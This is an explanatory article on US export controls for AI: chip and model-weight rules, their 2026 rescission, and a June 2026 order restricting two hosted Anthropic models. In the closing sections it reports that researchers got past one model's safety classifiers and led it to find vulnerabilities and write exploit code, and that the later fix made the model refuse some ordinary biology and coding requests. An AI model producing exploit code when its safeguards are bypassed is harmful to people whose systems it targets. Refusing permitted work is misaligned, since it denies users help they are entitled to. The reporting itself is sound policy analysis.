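# Export controls on advanced AI models: which models can be combined in a product or served abroad

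## What export controls are and which parts of an AI system they can reach

Export controls require a company to get a government license before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which are civilian products with a military application. The United States has extended its dual-use rules to AI in stages. It began controlling the advanced chips that train and run AI models in October 2022. A rule on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, was formally in effect from January 2025 to November 2026, but the government never enforced it. In June 2026 the government required a license even for using two models over the internet.

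A developer may want to license a model to a foreign firm, run it in a foreign data center, or sell a product that combines it with other companies' models. In each case the developer has to ask whether the law counts the transaction as an export, and then whether it needs an export license. These are separate questions because most American exports need no license.

### The statute, the agency and the item

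The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018, authorizes the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department licenses weapons under separate regulations and the Treasury Department administers sanctions, so a company can satisfy the EAR and still need another agency's permission. The basic definitions come from BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. In November 2026, BIS amended the version that had been in force on 7 April, deleting its paragraph on model weights.

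The EAR govern "items", which are commodities, software or technology. A commodity is a physical good, such as a chip. Technology, in this body of law, means information, such as a chip's circuit design. The law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq (2026) that ECRA's definition of technology covers information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a commodity, software or other technology, while the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". BIS classified model weights as technology when it listed them in 2025, even though a trained model seems like software, since it is a file of numbers that a computer needs to answer a prompt. Mayer Brown adds that the 2025 rule did not settle whether a model, as distinct from its weights, is also technology.

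An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, if it is of US origin (wherever it now is), or if it is foreign-made but contains enough US content or was made using certain US technology. This means only that BIS has jurisdiction over the item. Other parts of the regulations determine whether a license is required.

Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, an exclusion that matters a great deal for AI. BIS counts something as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance from an open website. (Encryption software and files for making firearms have stricter rules.) Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so on the ordinary reading the model stops being subject to the EAR on the day of release. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and they remain subject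 to the EAR. The developer offers hosted access, which lets people use the model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API), without receiving the weights. The developer's choice to publish or withhold something can therefore determine whether it is subject to the EAR. For example, results of fundamental research that a laboratory intends to publish are outside the regulations, but become subject to them if the laboratory later decides to keep the results proprietary.

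### What makes a license necessary

Every entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a five-character number, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced data-center chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. In 4E091, the entry for model weights that BIS removed in November 2026, the 4 stood for computers and the E for technology. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99 and usually don't need a license.

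Whether an item needs an export license usually depends on both its number on the list and its destination. Since 19 November 2026, for example, an exporter has needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exception for recipients that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is, provided the supplier reports to BIS every month.

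A license requirement can depend on the end user instead. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions, and a sale to a listed laboratory may need a license even if the same sale to an unlisted laboratory nearby would not. The requirement can also depend on the end use, if the exporter has "knowledge" of it. The newest control of this kind took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Under this rule, a shipment of chips to Norway needs a license if the exporter knows that the Norwegian data center will rent that much computing power to a company headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule in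 detail.

A license exception is a standing permission to export, under certain conditions, without applying for a license that would otherwise be required. The January 2025 rule on chips and weights included one called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It would have let companies based in allied and partner countries receive advanced chips and listed weights without an application, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. BIS never enforced that rule and deleted the exception in November 2026.

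An exporter that has no license exception applies for a license, and BIS judges the application under a review policy. The harshest ordinary policy is a presumption of denial. BIS can still approve a sale under this policy, but a chip seller applying to supply a Chinese customer should expect a refusal unless it can give BIS a reason to depart from the presumption. BIS can change the review policy without changing the license requirement. It revised the policy for certain semiconductors in January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

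These controls all work through published rules. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it, usually in confidence, that a named transaction now needs a license. The relevant example for AI is the letter of 12 June 2026 to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which required a license before any foreign person anywhere could have access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

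### What counts as an export

An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, whether a crate on a ship or a file attached to an email. A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, as when a Dutch firm forwards an American server to Turkey. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, as when a Malaysian company sells its server to another company in Malaysia. A foreign data center also makes an in-country transfer if it starts using its chips, without moving them, for a purpose that requires a license under the November 2026 rule.

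An export can also happen inside the United States, when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. This is called a deemed export, and it counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS rules, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either one in speech or writing. A foreign person is any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, or any entity not organized under US law. For example, an engineer in Texas who explains a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on a work visa has exported the design to India.

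The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which the machine executes. Someone who shares a password or other login details, knowing that this will release controlled technology without a required authorization, needs the same permission as for sharing the technology itself.

### How the rules follow items abroad

Much of the world's AI hardware is made outside the United States, and BIS controls it through foreign direct product rules, which bring a foreign-made item under US control because US technology or equipment helped to make it. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan produces an advanced data-center chip on machines that are themselves the product of listed American technology. The chip is subject to the EAR even if it has never been in the United States, and a Taiwanese company that ships it onward has to check BIS's license requirements. Morrison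 Foerster note that the November 2026 rule kept this provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips. In January 2025, BIS had added a similar rule for model weights, which made listed weights subject to the EAR if they were produced in a foreign data center running on controlled chips. BIS never enforced that rule and removed it on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records.

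Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product that incorporates controlled American parts stays outside the EAR if those parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or 10 percent for a short list of embargoed countries such as Iran. A $100,000 German scanner with $20,000 of controlled American components is therefore under the limit for India but over it for Iran. The same percentages apply to foreign software that incorporates controlled American software, and the seller must calculate the share and keep a record of the method. BIS allows no de minimis share for some items, including those covered by the data-center control of November 2026, so a foreign manufacturer cannot avoid that control by building American chips into a more expensive machine.

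### Four layers of an AI service

A chatbot relies on several components to answer a question, and an export control could apply to any of them. The lowest layer is the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled the most advanced chips since 7 October 2022. It reinforced those controls on 17 October 2023 and extended them to more destinations and uses on 19 November 2026.

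The chips hold the model's weights, which together with its architecture are enough to run it. In January 2025, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) first added the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models to the export control list. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed the entry from the list on 19 November 2026.

The Commerce Department first required a license for hosted access in its letter of 12 June 2026, which covered two Anthropic models. On 26 June, it lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign employees.

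The last layer is the individual output, the text or code that the model returns. Neither the 2025 weights rule nor the June letter specifically controlled outputs, but the ordinary definition of technology might still cover some of them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an answer could itself be technology if it contains the information someone needs to develop a controlled item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts this theory with some doubt. Under the theory, it would not matter whether the answer came from a model or an engineer. Most answers, such as a recipe or a meeting summary, would clearly fall outside the definition.

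The layers are less separate in practice than on paper because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A group of users sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the replies. The new model picks up some of the old one's abilities without anyone copying the weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of extracting capabilities from its models by systematic querying. A government that controls weights but not access therefore leaves open a way to transfer abilities, though it is slower and less complete than copying the weights.

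### One model, four ways to deliver it

Suppose a foreign firm downloads the weights of a California developer's closed-weight model to a server in its own country. This is an export under any interpretation of the rules, because the file leaves the United States. After 19 November 2026, no entry on the control list names model weights, so unless another entry covers the file, whether the export needs a license depends on the country, who the firm is and what it intends to do with the weights. If the developer had instead posted the weights on a public website for anyone to download, the published exclusion would apply.

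If the developer shares the model with no one but copies the weights to its own servers in a foreign data center, to give customers there faster service, it ordinarily still makes an export. The definition covers sending the weights out of the country and has no general exception for transfers within a company. BIS does exempt unclassified technology and software that a company sends or stores under end-to-end encryption, provided the company gives no third party the means of decryption and does not intentionally store the data in a D:5 country. An encrypted backup fits that exemption well, but a working server fits it less clearly because it has to decrypt the weights to use them. If the developer later moves the copy to a second foreign country, it makes a reexport. The chips in the data center are also subject to their own rules, and WilmerHale read the November 2026 control as covering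 a permitted customer who rents such chips and then provides AI models to a company in a D:5 country.

The traditional rules also cover the foreign employee in California fairly well if she works with the model's internals. If she opens the weights or reads the source code used to train them, the developer has probably released technology or source code to her, which is a deemed export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is uncertain because the classification of weights is unsettled. The Harvard Law Review considers access to weights a likely release of technology, but one could argue that weights are closer to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out. The rule does not apply if she holds a green card.

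A customer abroad can also use the model over an API while the weights remain on servers in the United States, so that only prompts and answers cross the border. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. For years companies took such access to be outside the EAR. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mondaq reports that the opinions were still on its website in mid-2026. On rented computing power, BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The letter to Anthropic applied the opposite interpretation to hosted models, and its legal basis is in dispute. A Canadian engineer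 in San Francisco who only types prompts into the model raises much the same question as a customer in Toronto, since neither of them ever sees the weights.

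## The license rule for model weights, 2025 to 2026

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before it left office. The rule added model weights to the control list and tightened the controls on chips. It took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so developers never had to apply for licenses under it. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026. It still shows developers which weights BIS wanted to control and whom it would allow to hold them.

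### Which weights the rule covered

The rule created ECCN 4E091, a control-list entry for an AI model's "parameters", which BIS defined as any values learned during training. The entry applied if the developer had used at least 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications) to train the model and had not published the weights. Fine-tuning and any other later training counted toward the total, but collecting and curating the training data did not.

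BIS used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's capability, citing research showing that models of a given design improve with more training computation. Developers of large models decide how much computation to use before they start training, so they would have known in advance whether the finished weights would be on the list. BIS chose 10^26 operations because companies already stored models trained with less computation all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a lower limit would have achieved little. It said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available.

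### How much training reaches the threshold

Researchers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The model uses about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four to work out how each parameter should change. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so one with a trillion (10^12) parameters needs about 6 × 10^12 operations per token. It therefore reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion (1.7 × 10^13) tokens.

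Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, and Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at several times the threshold. These figures are rough because outsiders infer them from evidence such as the size of the computing cluster and the length of the training run. But the gap is wide enough that GPT-4 was almost certainly outside the entry, while the two Grok models would have been inside it as long as xAI kept their weights private and no open model had caught up with them.

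The formula is easy to misapply to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists DBRX, an open-weight model from Databricks, as having 132 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active, and 12 trillion training tokens. The correct figure is 36 billion, which gives about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, or a fortieth of the threshold. Using all 132 billion would give a result nearly four times too high. By the same arithmetic, a trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active parameters would need more than 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

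Even a correct count can be a poor guide to what a model can do. With the same training compute, a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run but usually less capable. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent open models have used 20 times more data per parameter than one well-known set of scaling laws recommends. The rule would have treated a dense model of about 200 billion parameters trained on 80 trillion tokens much like the trillion-parameter model above.

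Distillation is a more serious problem for the threshold. A model that learned from the answers of a "teacher" model may have many of the teacher's abilities and still fall far below 10^26 if only its own training counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting both teacher models and data curation, as the European Commission's draft guidelines also do, whereas BIS expressly excluded curation. BIS also did not count computation after training, such as what a reasoning model uses to work through a question before answering.

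### Fine-tuned models and the best open model

Because fine-tuning counted, a company could have crossed the threshold by improving a model that was just below it. If a developer had spent 9 × 10^25 operations on a closed model and another 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning it, the total would have been 1.1 × 10^26, and the new weights would have been on the list.

BIS was more lenient toward people who built on open models. The entry did not cover published weights, and a company could train them further and keep the result private without bringing it under control, as long as the additional training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations a developer would need to match the best model published so far, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, a startup could add up to 5 × 10^25. Few companies that adapt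 a model for medical or legal work would come near that limit.

The same benchmark could raise the threshold for closed models. BIS excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to equal the best open model on a combination of widely used tests. So if someone released an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would drop off the list. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if they could download a better one for free. The government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to judge which open model was best. A developer could classify its own model using their guidance or ask BIS to classify it.

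The best open model could come from any country, so a Chinese laboratory could have taken American closed models off the US control list by publishing a strong enough open model. This might have happened often, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that open-weight models were on average only about three months behind the state of the art. Epoch AI compared abilities, while the exclusion compared amounts of computation, so the average is not an exact measure of how long a given model would have stayed listed. Still, it suggests that the control would mostly have covered models no more than a few months old.

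### Who could have received listed weights

The rule required a license to send listed weights anywhere in the world. The main exemption was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which depended on a list of favored countries. Besides the United States, the list included eighteen countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

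Under AIA, a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent were in one of these countries could have received listed weights without a license and kept them anywhere except Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). The company's nationality mattered more than the server's location. A California developer could have put its weights on its own machines in Frankfurt or São Paulo without a license, but it would have needed one to give a copy to a Brazilian company, even if that company kept the copy at a subsidiary in Frankfurt.

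A Brazilian company would probably not have got that license. The rule set a presumption of denial for end users based outside the favored countries. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the rule's text in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. BIS's explanation of the rule is inconsistent. BIS first says the presumption of denial applies to every application for weights, then says on the next page that applications for the favored countries would get a presumption of approval. The second description fits the text of the rule better.

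AIA also had security conditions, due to apply from 15 January 2026. The data center had to meet standards based on FedRAMP High, the US government's security baseline for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server core could not have windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. AGORA's copy of the rule also requires the operator to keep the weights on machines that no other organization uses, to vet staff who can enter unescorted, and to exclude anyone who has worked for the government or military of a D:5 country.

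One condition dealt with theft over a network. The operator had to work out the data rate each connection to the weights legitimately needed and cap the connection at that rate. If the capped rate was still high enough for someone to copy out the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict the connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed API. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, and copying it in six months requires only about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slower than almost any office connection.

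Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes where developers could store weights abroad in terms of three tiers of countries. No one could send listed weights to the embargoed third tier. Elsewhere, only companies from the favored first tier could store them, and only in data centers that met the security standards. A developer that rented space from a local provider in Brazil or India would have had to take care that the provider did not itself obtain the weights.

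Two common activities needed no license under the rule. A company based in a favored country could let its permanent, regular foreign employees work with listed weights without treating this as a deemed export. BIS also imposed no new restriction on apps and APIs, so a Brazilian company that could not easily have obtained a listed model's weights could still have used the model over the internet as much as it liked. BIS presented this as an advantage of the rule, because people around the world could benefit from a model while the developer kept control of the weights.

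### Weights trained outside the United States

BIS added section 734.9(l), a foreign direct product rule for weights, because a control that covered only American weights would have left developers free to train abroad. The rule applied to a closed model above the threshold if the developer had trained it outside the United States on chips or servers that were subject to the EAR and on the control list, whether or not any American had worked on the model. Legally, the data center was a "plant" and its chips were "major components" of it, so the weights were a product of American technology, much like a chip made on American machinery.

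If an Indian developer had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Mumbai, the weights would have been subject to the EAR from the start. The developer could still have kept them on its own servers and sold API access without a license, since it would not have been exporting or transferring them. It would have needed a license to copy them to its data center in Singapore or give them to another Indian company, and BIS would have presumed denial in both cases. If it had published the weights instead, the control would not have applied. A Korean developer in the same position could have used AIA to send its weights to its own data centers in most countries.

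BIS specified that the rule still covered foreign model weights after fine-tuning (further training) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), even if the developer did this work on chips that were not controlled.

Renting American computing power would not have helped the Indian developer either, since downloading the finished weights from Virginia to Mumbai is an export. BIS told cloud providers to treat such a customer as a "red flag" and ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider was supposed to apply for a license or tell the customer to do so. According to AGORA's text, a provider could otherwise aid and abet a violation. Abroad, data-center operators that had received chips under BIS's approval program for trusted operators could not train a listed model outside the favored countries without further permission. They could fine-tune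 one there, using up to 25 percent of the operations in its original training.

### The case for the rule and the objections to it

The best argument for controlling weights is that they are the one part of an advanced model that is both essential and hard to reproduce. BIS argued that architectures and code are often public or easy to reconstruct but are useless without the weights, and that training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips over several months. The United States was already trying to keep those chips from China, which would achieve little if a Chinese laboratory could obtain the finished weights from a third country.

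Mistakes would also be permanent, because anyone who has the weights can make unlimited copies, which isn't possible with a smuggled chip. They can remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with tasks such as building a biological weapon, which is much harder to do through an API. BIS hoped that releasing each generation of weights gradually would give the government time to study its risks. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case for denying advanced closed weights to "non-trusted actors" and for setting security standards, but stresses that the rule did not inhibit open release.

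Industry objected strongly, though mostly to the chip controls. In January 2025, Nvidia, Oracle and other companies publicly attacked the rule, arguing that limits on sales to most of the world would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. The list of favored countries was also open to criticism. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, so a French company could have received listed weights without a license, but a Polish company in the same single market could not. Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India were also missing. Companies had further grounds for complaint because BIS put the rule into effect before inviting comments.

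The provisions on weights were less burdensome than this suggests. Developers of the most advanced closed models rarely give anyone the weights, and the rule did not restrict API access, which is how most of their foreign customers use the models. The rule would have mainly hurt businesses outside the favored countries that wanted to run an advanced closed model on their own machines, and developers outside those countries that were training frontier models.

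It is less clear how much protection the license requirement would have provided. Thieves would not have applied for a license, so the part of the rule that helped against theft was its security conditions, which AIA attached to copies held abroad. A developer that kept its weights in California was not exporting them, so it did not have to meet the conditions, even though hackers could steal the weights there too. The license requirement would have done more to prevent legitimate foreign buyers from later passing the weights on.

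### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would publish a notice rescinding the rule, tell its enforcement staff not to enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement at some later date, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Only the instruction to enforcement staff came promptly.

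On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, but it withdrew the rule in mid-March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. The government's agenda of planned rules had described the rule as rescinding "portions" of the January 2025 changes. In late August 2026, eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still contained License Exception AIA, including its references to ECCN 4E091.

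This is why sources from before November 2026 disagree about whether the rule had been "rescinded". BIS announced a "rescission" in the title of its press release, and AGORA labels the rule "now defunct", which is fair as a description of practice. But an agency has to publish another rule to remove text from the Code of Federal Regulations; a press release is not enough. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) therefore says that BIS had yet to rescind the rule formally, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* makes the same distinction.

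Companies still could not safely ignore some parts of the January 2025 rule. Greenberg Traurig explains that the rule had moved some older license requirements for chips into a new section, and BIS was still enforcing those. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies were located. This complication did not affect model weights, which had not been controlled before January 2025.

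In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, for its opinion on whether BIS had suspended the rule lawfully. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to submit a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it takes effect. In its decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule under the act, so BIS should have submitted it.

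Lawyers disagreed about how much this mattered. Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that BIS had not validly excused anyone from complying with it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* treats the problem as a procedural irregularity. The GAO could not make BIS enforce the rule, and BIS did not begin enforcing it. But the license requirement was still in the regulations, so a developer that sent listed weights to a Brazilian company that summer without a license was relying on the agency's promise not to act.

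On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the controls on model weights by removing ECCN 4E091, License Exception AIA and the foreign direct product rule for weights. It did so in a rule that mostly concerned chips and foreign data centers.

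## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The weights rule did not cover apps or APIs, but the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 imposed a license requirement that restricted foreign access to two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. The requirement stayed in force until 30 June.

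### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for requests or answers that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*.

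These classifiers were important because Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Someone who completely defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have had access to much the same abilities. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It therefore set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, to leave a safety margin if a user got slightly past them.

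Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the US government and received its approval to release the model, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No license was needed at that point. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary system for testing new models before release and explicitly avoided licensing, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). But officials had made it clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

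Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### The letter of 12 June

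The administration contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides give different accounts of the next few hours. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and believed they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

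Some later accounts, such as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, so the deadline more likely applied to the earlier request for a voluntary withdrawal.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, phoned Amodei to tell him a letter was coming. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Indian Express gives the date as 13 June rather than 12 June because of the time difference.

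Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had to apply for a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic could apply through BIS's ordinary online portal (HEAL Security, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

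Lutnick invoked two powers, according to Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether either power covers the use of a hosted model.

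### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic's statement that evening described the order as a ban on access by any "foreign national", and some news reports said that only US citizens could still use the models. But the letter used the EAR's narrower term, "foreign person", which covers people on work visas but not green card holders. Green card holders could therefore have kept their access.

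An AI company does not normally record its users' citizenship or immigration status. It may know a user's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes either. Blocking every connection from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign persons inside the United States. Business customers made the problem harder because Anthropic often would not have known who used their products. If a Chicago software company had built Fable 5 into an accounting product, Anthropic would have known the company, but probably not a Canadian bookkeeper using the product.

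Anthropic could in principle have asked users to prove their status, but there was no time to do so on a Friday evening with the order already in effect. The company says it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Shutting out Americans was legal, but letting in even one foreign user could have broken the law, so Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It left its other models running.

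The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Without a license, an engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could not use Fable 5, even to help repair its safeguards. Employers usually know their staff's immigration status, so Anthropic could have enforced this part of the order without a shutdown, but only by dividing its teams by nationality.

The government seems to have wanted the shutdown. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back after receiving the letter and realizing he would have to take the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal. If the official is right, the nationality restriction was mainly a legal means of withdrawing the models from everyone. Export controls do not generally allow the government to stop an American company from serving Americans at home, but they had that effect here because the company could not separate its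 customers by nationality.

### From the shutdown to the return of Fable 5

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and talked to officials almost every day for two weeks. Its co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behavior in detail with government specialists. The Commerce Department led the technical discussions, which also included the NSA, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office. A source told Axios that this was far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical problem.

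On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Brown, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. He wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter came two weeks after the first, not one week as Mondaq states. The annex listed more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters figure repeated in The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

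If a bank was on the list, its French and Indian employees could use Mythos 5 along with their American colleagues, and the bank did not have to check anyone's nationality. The passage quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) mentions only employees, so a foreign contractor at the same bank might still have needed a license. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a company could not safely rely on the model for its security work.

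The second letter did not loosen the restrictions on Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards. This was likely because the government could approve Mythos 5's few users by name. Fable 5 was for the public, so its release depended on the safeguards that officials doubted. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn," he wrote on X, in a post reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The letter no longer required Anthropic to have a license to provide either model to anyone. S&P Global (2026) later described the restriction as "partially reversed", which was true on 26 June but not after 30 June.

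Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's services on 1 July, and to customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds soon afterwards. The license requirement had lasted 18 days. Axios refers to a 20-day showdown, which is correct if one counts both 12 June and 1 July.

Mythos 5 returned more slowly. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organizations, and the company was still coordinating with the government about other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. This coordination was voluntary, since the letter was no longer in force.

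### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that in a few of the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it now notifies the user, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, especially in everyday coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that days after the return, some users complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

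The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived in Washington wanting to show that it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA told the company its first changes were not good enough. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that officials want closed. But the favorable verdict on the old safeguards comes from Anthropic, and it fits poorly with an order that took the model offline because of them.

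Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks to the government quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of these. Fox Business reported on 30 June that it was not clear which changes or promises had persuaded officials to lift the controls.

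### How the government made the decision

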